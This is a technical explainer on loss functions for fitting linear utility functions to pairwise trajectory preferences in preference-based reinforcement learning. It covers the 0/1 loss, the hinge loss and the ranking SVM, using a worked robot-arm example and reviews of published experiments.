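# Loss functions for learning linear utility functions from pairwise preferences

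## Comparing two trajectories with a linear utility

Preference-based reinforcement learning is a family of methods for teaching a machine a task from comparisons. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent, such as a program or robot, adjusts its behaviour by trial and error to collect as much numerical reward as possible. Somebody must first write the formula for that reward, and a poor formula can spoil the result. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that is rewarded when its camera shows no dirt, and may therefore cover the dirt instead of removing it. In preference-based reinforcement learning, a person instead watches two recordings of the agent and picks the better one, and a learning algorithm fits a numerical function that ranks the recordings as the person did.

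The simplest utility function is a weighted sum of measured quantities, so learning it means finding the weights. The loss function guides this search by assigning a penalty to each of the person's answers, depending on how well the current weights reproduce that answer. Wirth and colleagues tabulated seven losses for linear utility functions: the 0/1 loss, the hinge loss of the ranking SVM, a piecewise linear penalty from inverse reinforcement learning, the sigmoid and cumulative normal likelihoods, an integrated piecewise likelihood, and a mixture of the 0/1 and sigmoid forms. These losses can lead to different weights for the same answers. Their source papers date mostly from 1999 to 2017.

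Much of the field has since turned to neural networks. *Advances in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (Abdelkareem, Shehata and Karray, 2024) focuses on them in its account of non-linear utilities. However, several robotics papers from 2026 still use weighted sums.

### From a trajectory to a number

A trajectory, written τ, is a finite sequence of states and actions that an agent produces. People can also compare single actions or single states, but in their survey, Wirth and colleagues judge whole trajectories the least demanding for the person, who only has to look at the outcomes. The algorithm must then work out which steps earned the preference. Both trajectories in a pair normally start from the same state. Otherwise the person might prefer one only because it started from a better state, and Wirth and colleagues knew of no algorithm that could handle pairs with different starting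 states.

The learner works with a feature vector ψ(τ), a short list of numbers that describes the trajectory. Suppose a robot arm carries a full cup towards a shelf, and for each step a designer records two features φ(s, a): how far the cup moved towards the shelf, and how level it stayed. One three-step trajectory has the step features (1, 1), (1, 1) and (0.5, 1), which add up to ψ = (2.5, 3). Another has (1, 0), (0.5, 1) and (0.5, 0), which add up to (2, 1). The linear utility then multiplies each total by a weight:

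U(τ) = θ·ψ(τ) = θ₁ψ₁(τ) + θ₂ψ₂(τ) + …

Where the trajectory features are sums of step features, the same number splits up step by step:

U(τ) = θ·Σₜ φ(sₜ, aₜ) = Σₜ θ·φ(sₜ, aₜ)

Each term on the right is a reward for one step. The person never gave these rewards, but once the weights are known, any standard reinforcement learning algorithm can maximise their sum. Many papers include a discount factor γ in the sum, which would make later steps count for less. Wirth and colleagues report that everyone sets it to 1 in practice, because a person judging a recording should not have to think about discounting. Some trajectory features do not split into one term per step. In papers from 2011 and 2012, Riad Akrour and his co-authors grouped similar states into clusters and used the share of a trajectory that fell into each cluster. This share depends on the trajectory's length, so it yields no direct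 reward for a step.

*A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* (2026) justifies the weighted sum by repeating Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's argument from 2000 that linear functions take little computation and are usually sufficient, because a designer can put any curvature into the features. The paper adds that people can read the weights. This is a fair case, but it depends heavily on the designer's choice of features. If the person dislikes the noise the arm makes and no feature measures noise, the learner can only treat answers that reflect this dislike as mistakes.

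*Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) criticises scoring trajectories by summing over steps. It describes two short clips of a car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is about to crash but has not yet hit anything. In the second, it avoids a crash but gets scraped. The first clip has the higher sum, though most people would surely judge the second to be better. The paper instead scores a clip by regret, the amount by which its decisions fall short of the best ones available. In its grid-world task, regret predicted human answers better than the sum did. The drawback for the learner is that regret is not linear in the candidate weights, because it depends on what the best behaviour would be under them. The objection to summing applies mainly to excerpts, since the paper shows that the two models coincide for complete trajectories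 that start in the same state and involve no chance.

### One difference vector per comparison

Suppose the person prefers the first cup trajectory to the second. The quantity on which nearly everything else depends is the utility difference

d = U(preferred) − U(rejected) = θ·(ψ(preferred) − ψ(rejected))

Here the difference of the feature vectors is x = (2.5, 3) − (2, 1) = (0.5, 2). The utility ranks the pair as the person did if θ·x is positive, and the other way round if it is negative, in which case the comparison is violated. Since only the difference matters, the learner can keep a single vector x for each comparison and discard the original two. It then looks for weights θ that make θ·x positive.

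Learning θ from comparisons resembles linear classification. A linear classifier sorts points into two classes by the sign of w·x + b, where the intercept b shifts the dividing line away from the origin. With comparisons, a constant added to every utility cancels in the subtraction, so there is no intercept and the dividing line must pass through the origin. The second class is also redundant, because swapping the two trajectories in a pair changes the sign of both the difference vector and the answer, which leaves the condition on θ unchanged.

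Herbrich, Graepel and Obermayer (1999), in *Support Vector Learning for Ordinal Regression*, used this reduction to learn how to rank documents. Joachims (2002), in *Optimizing Search Engines using Clickthrough Data*, applied it to search engine clicks, treating a user who skips the second result and clicks the third as preferring the third. Ranking then becomes a classification problem on difference vectors, which adapted classification software can solve. Theory about classification also applies. Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024), in *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, use known results about learning halfspaces (the set of points on one side of a plane) to ask when a learner can predict a person's future answers and when it can recover the weights themselves. These aims are separate because quite different weights may give the same answers on the pairs that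 come up.

A linear utility cannot reproduce cyclic preferences, because it assigns one number to each trajectory. If someone prefers a to b, b to c and c to a, the three difference vectors add up to zero. Their values of d therefore also add up to zero, whatever the weights, and cannot all be positive. A general classifier on pairs could reproduce the cycle if it were free to judge each pair separately.

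### Five comparisons that no weights satisfy

The cup-carrying arm example now has a data set of five comparisons and two candidate weight vectors. Candidate A = (1, 0) counts only progress towards the shelf, and candidate B = (0, 1) counts only how level the cup stays.

| Comparison | Difference vector x | d under A | d under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
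| 3 | (0.5, 2) | 0.5 | 2 |
| 4 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | (−3, −0.2) | −3 | −0.2 |

A violates one comparison by a large margin, while B violates two by small margins. The fifth answer causes the difficulty, because the person chose a trajectory that made much less progress and was slightly less level. Perhaps they pressed the wrong button or saw something that neither feature measures.

Comparisons are separable when some weight vector satisfies all of them at once. These five are not. To see it, take 7 copies of the first vector, 59 of the fourth and 11 of the fifth:

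7·(0.5, 2) + 59·(0.5, −0.2) + 11·(−3, −0.2) = (0, 0)

So for any θ, 7 times the first d plus 59 times the fourth plus 11 times the fifth equals zero, which means the three cannot all be positive. This is the same obstacle as a cycle of preferences, except that the vectors here need different multiples to cancel.

A learner hardly needs a loss function when the data are separable. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* (2026) explains that each answer from an error-free teacher cuts the space of weight vectors in two and rules out one side. *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions* keeps cutting until only a small region of weights remains, and *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (2026) uses a linear program to find a point inside that region. No weight vector satisfies all five comparisons above, so the learner needs a rule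 for weighing one large violation against several small ones.

### Total loss, likelihood and posterior

The usual rule adds up one penalty per comparison:

L(θ) = Σᵢ αᵢ ℓ(dᵢ)

The function ℓ turns a utility difference into a penalty, and αᵢ sets how much comparison i matters. A designer might want a large αᵢ for comparisons that involve accidents, for example. Wirth and colleagues found that all the available methods gave every comparison the same importance, so the shape of ℓ determines how much influence each answer has. Gradient descent lowers the total penalty in small steps. In each step, comparison i moves the weights in the direction of its vector xᵢ, by an amount proportional to −ℓ′(dᵢ), the downward slope of the penalty at dᵢ. The fifth comparison, with d = −3, therefore moves the weights a lot if the loss is steep there and very little if it is flat.

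The shape of the loss also determines how hard it is to find the best weights. Every local minimum of a convex loss is also a global one, so standard solvers find the best weights from any starting point. Since d is linear in θ, a penalty that is convex in d gives a total loss that is convex in θ, for any number of comparisons. Several of the seven losses are not convex.

Some of them start out as penalties and others as probabilities. In the second case the designer writes down a noise model: the person compares the two utilities but adds some random error, and so gives the observed answer with probability p = F(d). Ge and colleagues put the usual models into this form, where F rises with d and equals one half at d = 0, because a person who sees no difference can only guess. The probability of the observed answer, as a function of the weights, is its likelihood. If the errors are independent,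 the likelihood of all the answers is the product of the separate ones, and the best weights make that product as large as possible. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum and the maximum into a minimum:

−log Πᵢ pᵢ = Σᵢ −log pᵢ

So −log p can serve as a loss, where p is the probability the model gave to the observed answer. With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5, and 4.605 when p is 0.01. The noise model thus determines how heavily to penalize an unlikely answer, whereas a penalty chosen without a noise model leaves that decision to the designer.

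A likelihood opens up another choice. The learner can keep the single weight vector with the lowest loss, or it can keep the whole posterior, the probability distribution over weight vectors once the answers are in:

Pr(θ | answers) ∝ Pr(θ) Πᵢ pᵢ

The factor Pr(θ) is the prior, which expresses what the designer believed about the weights before asking anything. Wirth and colleagues call the single best estimate the more optimistic option, as it disregards uncertainty. The posterior usually takes more computation, since most methods have to approximate it by random sampling. If the only task is to rank trajectories by expected utility, a linear utility needs only the posterior mean of θ, because the average of θ·ψ over the posterior equals the average θ times ψ. The full distribution is more useful for deciding what to ask next. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based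 Learning of Reward Functions*, choose the question whose answer will rule out the most weight vectors. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* shows that the mean can be accurate while much uncertainty remains. A single comparison whose difference vector happens to point along the true weights gives a mean in exactly the right direction but rules out only half of all possible directions.

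Neither option guarantees good behaviour. Wirth and colleagues warn that, in general, it is unclear whether a low loss on comparisons leads to a good policy (the agent's rule for choosing actions), because what an agent can achieve also depends on how its environment responds.

### The length of the weight vector

Multiplying θ by 10 multiplies every utility by 10 but doesn't change the order of the trajectories, so the same comparisons are satisfied as before. Most losses still change, because they depend on the size of d as well as its sign.

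If the length of θ is unconstrained, the fit can fail. On the first three comparisons alone, where candidate B gives d = 2, 10B gives 20 and 100B gives 200. Under a noise model whose probabilities approach 1 as d grows, the loss approaches zero but never reaches a minimum, so the learner would keep lengthening θ forever without learning anything new about the person. A penalty of plain −d is worse because it has no lower bound even on all five comparisons, where B scores −5.6 in total and 10B scores −56. The logistic loss does have a minimum on all five, because lengthening θ also increases the loss on the violated comparisons, but a designer can seldom rely on the data to contain such mistakes.

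One remedy is to penalize large weights. Herbrich and colleagues and Joachims both add a term in the squared norm ‖θ‖² (the sum of the squared weights) to the total, with a constant C that sets how heavily violations count relative to this term. A normal prior on the weights also gives a squared penalty. If the designer expects each weight to follow a normal distribution around zero with variance σ², the negative logarithm of the prior is ‖θ‖²/(2σ²) plus a constant. *Residual Reward Models* (2025) centres its normal prior on a reward supplied by the designer, so the penalty grows with the distance from that first guess.

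The other solution is to bound the weights, and papers do this in different ways. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) and *CRED* (2026), both on robots that choose their own questions, allow a norm of at most 1. *ToM-2 Understanding Statements for Teacher-Guided Preference Learning* requires a norm of exactly 1. *Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* keeps each weight between −1 and 1 in its linear program, and Ge and colleagues use non-negative weights that sum to 1.

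These conventions are not quite interchangeable because, under a noise model, the length of θ acts as a measure of how consistent the person is. A longer θ makes every d larger and every answer more predictable. Knox and colleagues point out that scaling the reward has the same effect as changing the temperature, which sets how random the answers are. A learner that leaves the length free therefore doesn't need a separate noise setting, but one that fixes the norm at 1 does. Penalising length requires care because it also pushes the learner towards concluding that the person answers at random.

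Candidates A and B meet all the bounds just listed. Both have length 1, so neither can gain an advantage merely by being longer.

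## Counting violated comparisons: the 0/1 loss

The simplest penalty is one point for every answer that the utility fails to reproduce:

ℓ(d) = 1 if d ≤ 0, and 0 if d > 0

If every comparison has the same importance, the total is a count of mistakes. On the five cup comparisons, candidate A scores 1 and candidate B scores 2, so this loss favours A. Pairs with d = 0 also count as mistakes, because otherwise the learner could get a perfect score without ranking anything by setting all the weights to zero, which makes every d zero.

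Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann (2016), in *Model-Free Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, start from this loss because the person's feedback is binary. The learner needs no assumption about how the size of d relates to the person's certainty. The fifth comparison adds one point to A's loss at d = −3, as it would at −0.01 or −300. This fixed penalty helps if the person pressed the wrong button. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* (2020) describes the usual convex substitutes as more sensitive to outliers. But if the person had a good reason for the fifth answer, the count doesn't show how badly A fits it. In their survey, Wirth and colleagues object that a binary loss has no degrees of violation, which a learner needs to trade preferences off against each other.

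The survey also gives a threshold form, I(d ≤ ε), where the indicator I equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The preferred trajectory's utility must now exceed the other's by more than ε. With ε = 1, A fails all five comparisons while B still fails two, so B now has the lower loss. However, 3A ranks every pair as A does and raises the first four differences to 1.5, which brings the loss back down to 1. A threshold is therefore only meaningful if the designer also fixes the length of θ.

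### A flat loss with many minima

Without a threshold, only the direction of θ matters. The cup example has two features, so the angles from 0° to 360° cover every case. The angles below are measured from A (0°) toward B (90°).

| Direction of θ | Violated comparisons | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|
| −14° to 68° (contains A) | 5 | 1 |
| 68° to 94° (contains B) | 4, 5 | 2 |
| 94° to 166° | 4 | 1 |
| 166° to 248° | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 4 |
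| 248° to 274° | 1, 2, 3 | 3 |
| 274° to 346° | 1, 2, 3, 5 | 4 |

The loss is constant within each row and jumps at the borders. Its gradient is zero wherever it exists, so gradient descent cannot use it (He and Little, 2023, *An efficient, provably optimal algorithm for the 0-1 loss linear classification problem*). For a learner that starts at B, turning 22 degrees back towards A or 4 degrees the other way would remove a mistake, but the zero gradient indicates neither direction.

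The table also shows that the loss is not convex, because B lies between two regions with a lower loss. Both regions are global minima, since their weights violate only one comparison and no weights satisfy all five. The 0/1 loss therefore gives no reason to choose between them, although they describe opposite tasks. A rewards the arm for moving towards the shelf, while the vector (−0.8, 0.6), which also has length 1 and lies in the third row, rewards it for moving away.

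The ties remain even when the data are separable. If θ satisfies every comparison, so does any positive multiple of θ. If θ and θ′ both satisfy every comparison, so does their sum, because θ·x and θ′·x are both positive for every difference vector x. The solutions therefore form a cone that starts at the origin. Without the fifth answer, the cone would contain all weights with θ₁ > 0 and θ₂ between −0.25θ₁ and 2.5θ₁. Both (1, 2) and (1, −0.2) lie inside it, although the first puts most of its weight on keeping the cup level and the second mildly rewards tilting it.

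Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann list these ties among three problems with minimising the 0/1 loss. Another is that the differences can become arbitrarily small. The vector (1, 2.49) satisfies the fourth comparison with d = 0.002, which counts the same as A's 0.5, although a tiny error in measuring a feature could reverse it. Shrinking θ also shrinks every difference. The third problem is that the features must allow a linear function to approximate the utility, a condition that would apply to any loss in this family. To meet it, they give each state its own weight in small discrete tasks and use radial basis functions, which are bumps centred on observed states and actions, in continuous ones. For the ties and the small differences, they add a sigmoid term that rewards larger differences.

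### How hard it is to find the minimum

A learner could search for the best weights directly, without using gradients. In *The Densest Hemisphere Problem* (1978), Johnson and Preparata studied how to find the vector x that makes x·P positive for as many points P as possible. The problem came from political science, where each point represents a voter's preferences on several issues and the aim is to find a position that a majority would support. If the points are instead difference vectors, x is the weight vector that satisfies as many comparisons as possible.

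The problem is NP-complete when the number of dimensions can grow. No known algorithm solves NP-complete problems in time that grows only polynomially with their size, and a fast algorithm for one would solve all the others too. The proof translates a logic problem known to be hard into points whose coordinates are all whole numbers between −4 and 4, so the difficulty does not depend on large or fractional coordinates.

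An approximate answer that satisfies at least half the comparisons is easy to find. If a θ that produces no ties violates more than half of them, −θ violates fewer than half. Fricke (2006), in *Points on Hemispheres*, proves that some open hemisphere contains at least half of any finite set of points on a sphere. Guaranteeing more than half is hard even when the data are almost separable. If some θ reproduces 99% of the answers, no fast algorithm can guarantee weights that reproduce even 51% of them, unless every NP problem has a fast solution. Bhattacharyya, Ghoshal and Saket (2017), in *Hardness of learning noisy halfspaces using polynomial thresholds*, credit two groups with proving this independently in 2006. The theorem concerns classifiers with an intercept, but it also applies to comparisons because an intercept amounts to the weight of one extra feature. Bhattacharyya and colleagues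 extend it to learners that may answer with a polynomial of any fixed degree, so adding squares and products of the features does not remove the difficulty.

These results concern the worst case. Separable data remain easy, although *Complexity Theoretic Limitations on Learning Halfspaces* (2015) notes that the problem seems to become much harder as soon as the best possible error is slightly above zero. The theorems also assume that the mistakes can fall anywhere, as if an adversary had placed them. Bhattacharyya and colleagues report, from work of the late 1990s, that efficient algorithms approach the best possible accuracy if each answer is wrong independently with the same probability. Similar guarantees exist for adversarial mistakes when the points follow certain well-behaved distributions.

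The problem is also manageable when there are few features. For n comparisons and a fixed number d of features, Johnson and Preparata give an algorithm that takes on the order of n^(d−1) log n steps, which they recommend for d up to about 4. A more recent exact method by He and Little has a running time of order N^(D+1) for N points in D dimensions. They put its worst case at 1.2 seconds for 150 points in three dimensions, compared with roughly 317 years for an earlier branch-and-bound method. Their classifier has an intercept, so this corresponds to 150 comparisons on four features. A designer with four features can therefore compute the minimum. For 150 comparisons on ten features, the same formula gives about 6 × 10²¹ steps.

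It is less clear whether the exact minimum is worth computing, and the evidence comes from classification rather than preferences. He and Little report that exact minimization gave higher test accuracy than approximate methods on most of their data sets. *Robust binary classification with the 01 loss* found that earlier direct solvers performed worse than convex ones on real data. *Local Duality for Sparse Support Vector Machines* (2026) argues from experiments on small public data sets that even a local minimum of a 0/1-based loss can beat the global minimum of the hinge loss, but only for some hyperparameter settings.

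There is a theoretical reason to keep trying to minimize the 0/1 loss. Convex substitutes may produce an inferior linear rule when the assumed model is wrong, according to *Developing Performance-Guaranteed Biomarker Combination Rules with Integrated External Information under Practical Constraint* (2026), which instead replaces the indicator with a smooth curve that approaches it. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (2014) states that the standard guarantees for convex substitutes do not apply to linear classifiers. In preference learning, this problem matters most when the designer has left out a feature that the person cares about.

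### Preferences from rated conversations

For the 0/1 loss, Wirth and colleagues cite *Preference-learning based inverse reinforcement learning for dialog control* (Sugiyama, Meguro and Minami, 2012). The same researchers also described the method in a Japanese conference paper that year, *Dialog Control via Preference-learning based Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They wanted to build a conversational agent that listens attentively. Such an agent has to decide, for example, whether to ask a question or express sympathy next. A reward for good listening is hard to write, so they tried to learn one from conversations between people.

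Sugiyama (2016) describes the data in *Building Open-domain Conversational Agent by Statistical Learning with Various Large-scale Corpora*. Ten listeners and 37 speakers held 1,259 conversations, and the researchers labelled each sentence with one of 32 types. Two annotators who had not taken part then rated every conversation from 1 to 7 for how much they would have felt heard as the speaker. Nobody compared two conversations directly, so the learner formed pairs from the ratings and treated the higher-rated conversation as preferred. Sugiyama and colleagues reasoned that a harsh annotator might give a 3 where a lenient one gives a 6, even though both would rank the conversations in the same order. To reduce noise, the Japanese paper uses only pairs whose ratings differ by at least 2 points.

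The learned weights are rewards for moving from one type of user sentence to another. The score of a conversation adds up the value of each of the agent's choices, where a value is the reward expected over the next two steps. The second step assumes that the agent picks the best available action, and this maximum makes the score piecewise linear in the weights, so it is not quite the θ·ψ of a linear utility. The objective to maximise simplifies to

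L(θ) = (pairs that θ ranks as the annotator did) / (all pairs)

One minus this share is the average 0/1 loss, so the survey's label fits the objective. The survey also attributes the threshold ε to this work, but neither the Japanese paper nor the thesis puts a threshold on the difference in scores. The 2-point gap applies to the annotators' ratings.

The label fits the optimisation less well. Since the gradient of L is zero, the algorithm instead adds up the gradients of the score differences for only the wrongly ranked pairs and passes the sum to L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimiser. These are the gradients of a different loss, max(0, −d), which grows with the size of the violation. On the cup data, this loss restores the influence of the fifth comparison, which the 0/1 loss removes. Starting from A, three plain gradient steps of size 0.1 lead to (0.1, −0.06), and the number of violations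 rises from one to four. Sugiyama and colleagues did use L to judge when the algorithm had converged.

They compared their method with two others. Maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning treats its examples as equally good, so it could learn only from the highly rated conversations. A reinforcement learning method used the ratings directly as rewards. In one test, each method trained on one annotator's ratings and predicted the other's. The two annotators agreed on 63.2% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. The preference method ranked significantly more pairs correctly than either of the other methods. Its correlation with the second annotator's ratings was 0.200, close to the 0.211 between the two annotators, while the reinforcement learning method reached 0.069 and the maximum entropy method −0.001.

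Sugiyama and colleagues suggest on this basis that the learned scores could stand in for a human evaluator. The second test makes this look optimistic. On conversations where the annotators' ratings differed by at most 1 point, the method reached a correlation of 0.363, against 0.817 between the annotators. Selecting these conversations raises the human figure, but the gap also suggests that the method came close to the annotators in the first test in large part because they agreed so little. All of these tests used recorded conversations, and none changed only the loss. The results support learning from rankings instead of raw ratings, but give no evidence that the 0/1 loss is better than another loss.

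### The count as a likelihood

The most direct way to turn the count into a likelihood is p = I(d > 0), which assumes that the person never errs. Wirth, Fürnkranz and Neumann use this form as one part of their likelihood. In the survey's table of losses, the indicator appears as I(d < 0), both on its own and in the mixture with the sigmoid. This must be a mistake, because d is positive for satisfied comparisons in the survey too, and a program that used the printed formula would learn the person's preferences in reverse.

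Even with the right sign, the strict indicator penalizes a violation much more heavily than the 0/1 loss does. Its negative logarithm is 0 for a satisfied comparison and infinite for a violated one, so a single violation rules out a weight vector. On separable data, the posterior is the prior restricted to the cone of solutions. On the five cup comparisons, every weight vector has likelihood zero, so the posterior is undefined.

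Allowing for mistakes solves this. Suppose the person gives the wrong answer with a fixed probability q, below one half, whatever the trajectories. Then p is 1 − q for a satisfied comparison and q for a violated one. For n comparisons of which v are violated, the negative logarithm of the likelihood is

−n log(1 − q) + v log((1 − q)/q)

The first term does not depend on θ, and the second is a positive constant times v. For any q below one half, maximising this likelihood is therefore the same as minimising the 0/1 loss. With q = 0.1, A has a likelihood of 0.9⁴ × 0.1 = 0.0656 and B has 0.9³ × 0.1² = 0.0073, so each extra violation makes a weight vector nine times less likely. With q = 0.3, the factor is only 2.3. A smaller q makes the learner more confident in the best weights but does not change which weights are best.

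This is the same random noise under which efficient learning is possible. It is a crude description of people because it makes a mistake just as likely between two nearly identical trajectories as between a full cup and a spilled one. The posterior is still useful because it shows ties that a single best estimate would hide. If all directions of θ are equally likely beforehand and q is 0.1, then after the five answers the region around A has a probability of 52%, and the region where the arm should move away from the shelf has 46%. A question about two trajectories that keep the cup equally level but make different progress would distinguish between these regions.

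## The hinge loss of the ranking SVM

The 0/1 loss is flat, so its gradient gives a learner no direction in which to change the weights. The hinge loss adds a slope:

ℓ(d) = max(0, 1 − d)

The hinge loss of a comparison is zero if the preferred trajectory's utility exceeds the other's by at least 1. Below that margin, the loss grows by one for every unit that the difference d falls, so a tie has a loss of 1 and a difference of −3 has a loss of 4. On the cup data, the hinge loss reverses the order of the two candidates.

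| Comparison | Hinge loss under A | Hinge loss under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 and 3 | 0.5 each | 0 each |
| 4 | 0.5 | 1.2 |
| 5 | 4 | 1.2 |
| Total | 6.0 | 2.4 |

The fifth comparison accounts for two thirds of A's total loss. A ranks the other four correctly, but they still add to the loss because their d of 0.5 is less than 1. Doubling A would remove those four losses but raise the fifth to 7. Setting all the weights to zero would rank nothing, yet the total loss would be 5, one point per comparison, which is lower than A's.

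The hinge loss is never below the 0/1 loss, because it is at least 1 for every violated comparison and at least 0 for the rest. Its total is therefore an upper bound on the number of violations. B's total of 2.4 means that B violates at most two comparisons, but A's total of 6.0 gives no useful bound, since there are only five comparisons. Tran, Phung and Venkatesh (2014), in *Learning Rank Functionals*, cite a similar result for web search, where the pairwise hinge loss also limits how far a ranking falls short of a perfect NDCG. NDCG is a standard score that gives most credit for the top of the list.

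The loss is also convex, because it is the larger of two linear functions, 0 and 1 − d, so standard solvers can minimise it. The learner uses it as an upper bound on the number of mistakes, which is hard to minimise directly.

### The margin and the length of the weights

The ranking SVM (support vector machine) combines the hinge loss with a penalty on long weight vectors. In the form that Joachims gave it in 2002, the learner solves this problem:

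minimise ½‖θ‖² + C Σᵢ ξᵢ

subject to θ·xᵢ ≥ 1 − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0 for every comparison i

The slack ξᵢ is the amount by which comparison i may fall short of the required difference of 1. Since slack costs something, the solver makes each ξᵢ as small as the constraints allow, which is max(0, 1 − dᵢ). The problem is therefore the same as minimising

½‖θ‖² + C Σᵢ max(0, 1 − θ·xᵢ)

The version with slacks has a quadratic objective and linear constraints, so many existing solvers can handle it. The squared norm also makes the objective strictly convex in θ, so exactly one θ is optimal.

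Without the norm term, the required difference of 1 would have little effect on separable data, because any weights that satisfy all the comparisons could be scaled up to meet it. With the norm term, the learner looks for the shortest weight vector that reaches 1 on every comparison. The margin is the distance from the dividing line, θ·x = 0, to the nearest difference vector. A difference vector x lies at a distance of θ·x/‖θ‖ from the line, so if the smallest θ·x is exactly 1, the margin is 1/‖θ‖. The shortest θ therefore gives the largest margin.

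The first four cup comparisons are separable. The solution cone contains (1, 2), but that vector gives the fourth comparison a d of only 0.1. To raise this to 1, the vector must be scaled to (10, 20), which has a length of 22.4. The shortest vector that reaches 1 on all four comparisons is (2, 0), which is candidate A at twice its length. Its margin is 0.5, compared with 0.045 for the direction of (1, 2). Choosing the shortest vector breaks the ties that the 0/1 loss leaves, and it favours weights whose predicted preferences are less likely to change because of a small error in measuring a feature.

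Herbrich and colleagues justify a large margin theoretically. They bound the probability that a utility with no mistakes on the training pairs ranks a new pair wrongly, and the bound falls as the smallest utility difference within a training pair grows. Their theorem does not cover training data with violated comparisons, which require the slacks.

The number 1 is arbitrary. If a designer requires a difference of 10 and also multiplies C by 10, the best θ becomes ten times as long. The units of the features, however, matter. Recording progress in centimetres instead of decimetres multiplies that feature by ten, so a tenth of the former weight produces the same utilities. The norm term then penalises reliance on progress much less than before, which may change the learned trade-off between progress and a level cup. Designers therefore usually have to bring the features to comparable scales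 before learning θ.

### What C trades off

The constant C sets the price of slack relative to length. The table gives the exact solutions for the first four cup comparisons.

| C | Best θ | d for comparisons 1 to 3 | d for comparison 4 | 1/‖θ‖ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | (0.17, 0.46) | 1 | −0.01 | 2.05 |
| 1 | (0.64, 0.34) | 1 | 0.25 | 1.39 |
| 10 | (2, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

At C = 10, the penalty on slack is high enough that every comparison has a margin of at least 1. At C = 1, the fourth comparison falls short of that margin by 0.75, but θ is much shorter. At C = 0.1, the learned weights even violate the fourth comparison slightly, although weights that satisfy all four exist. A small C makes sense if the designer suspects that some answers are mistakes, but on clean data it produces a worse fit to correct answers.

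No formula gives the right C in advance. In his first experiment, Joachims tried four values between 0.001 and 0.01 and kept the one with the lowest leave-one-out error, which measures how well the weights predict training answers left out of the fit. Herbrich and colleagues fixed C at 1,000,000, which penalizes slack so heavily that the learner uses almost none where it can avoid it. They also leave out the factor ½ before the squared norm, so their C must be twice as large as Joachims's to give the same weights. Anyone who copies a value of C from a paper needs to check which form the paper uses.

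### Which comparisons determine the weights

At the minimum, the pull of the norm term towards zero exactly balances the pulls of the comparisons. This gives a simple formula for the best weights:

θ = Σᵢ αᵢ xᵢ, with 0 ≤ αᵢ ≤ C

A comparison with d above 1 has αᵢ = 0, because the hinge is flat there. One with d below 1 has αᵢ = C, because the hinge has the same slope everywhere below 1. At d = 1 the hinge has a corner, and αᵢ can take any value from 0 to C. The comparisons with a positive αᵢ are the support vectors.

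In the C = 1 row above, the fourth comparison has the full α of 1, and the first three, which are identical, share a total of 0.27. The formula then gives θ = 0.27·(0.5, 2) + (0.5, −0.2), which is (0.64, 0.34) after rounding. If the person answered one more question, with the difference vector (2, 1), its d would be 1.61. Because this is greater than 1, the new comparison would not be a support vector, and the learner could delete it without changing θ. The same is true of any comparison whose d is greater than 1.

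The formula also allows a non-linear utility, because the solver needs only the inner products between feature vectors. A kernel function can replace these with inner products in a larger feature space. The utility is then linear in the new features but non-linear in the original ones.

The optimization problem that Herbrich and colleagues give for finding the αᵢ includes an unnecessary condition, that the α values of pairs whose first item is preferred have the same sum as those of pairs whose second item is preferred. This condition belongs to classifiers with an intercept, but an intercept cancels out in comparisons. If a program always puts the preferred trajectory first, the condition forces every αᵢ, and therefore every weight, to zero, so an implementation should leave it out.

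### From ranked documents to search clicks

Herbrich and colleagues developed the method in 1999 to predict ordered grades for documents, such as "relevant", "partially relevant" and "irrelevant". A standard classifier ignores the order of the grades, and regression assumes that the distances between them are known. Their method fits a utility function to pairs of documents with different grades, then places the boundary between two neighbouring grades halfway between the closest utilities from the two grades.

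Herbrich and colleagues first tested the method on 1,000 artificial points in a square, with five grades derived from a noisy curved utility. After training on 5 to 45 points, it put fewer pairs in the wrong order than a multi-class SVM did. Support vector regression performed almost equally well, which they attribute to a tolerance setting that matched the spacing of its grades. In the second test, on 107 medical documents for a single query, the method again beat the multi-class SVM after training on 6 to 24 documents. The second test was very small, and the multi-class SVM was at a disadvantage because it treated the grades as unrelated classes.

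Joachims applied the idea to search clicks but dropped Herbrich and colleagues' assumption that all objects lie on one scale. He compares pages only if they appeared for the same query. Similarly, preference-based reinforcement learning normally compares trajectories only if they start in the same state.

To collect data, Joachims built a search engine called Striver that merged the results of five others. He trained it on 112 of his own queries from October 2001. The features included a page's position on each engine, the overlap between the query and the title, and about 20,000 mostly binary features, such as the page's domain. For each page he had clicked, he also added 50 artificial comparisons that placed it above other randomly chosen results, which kept the learned ranking close to the original ones. As the training set grew to 80 queries, the share of held-out preferences that the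 learned weights violated fell to about 10%, far below the share that Google and MSNSearch violated.

He then gave Striver to about 20 researchers and students at the University of Dortmund and retrained it on 260 of their queries. In the test, Striver interleaved its learned ranking with a competing one, so that a user reading from the top saw almost the same number of links from each.

| Rival ranking | More clicks on learned ranking | More clicks on rival | Equal number of clicks | No clicks |
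|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 29 queries | 13 | 27 | 19 |
| MSNSearch | 18 | 4 | 7 | 11 |
| Unlearned merger of the engines | 21 | 9 | 11 | 11 |

All three differences were significant at the 95% level. The weights also made sense for this group. The largest, 0.60, was for the match between the query and a page's abstract, and a page's score fell by 0.38 if no engine ranked it first. However, none of the rival rankings was trained on this group's clicks. The experiment therefore supports learning from comparisons, but it cannot show that the hinge loss works better than another loss.

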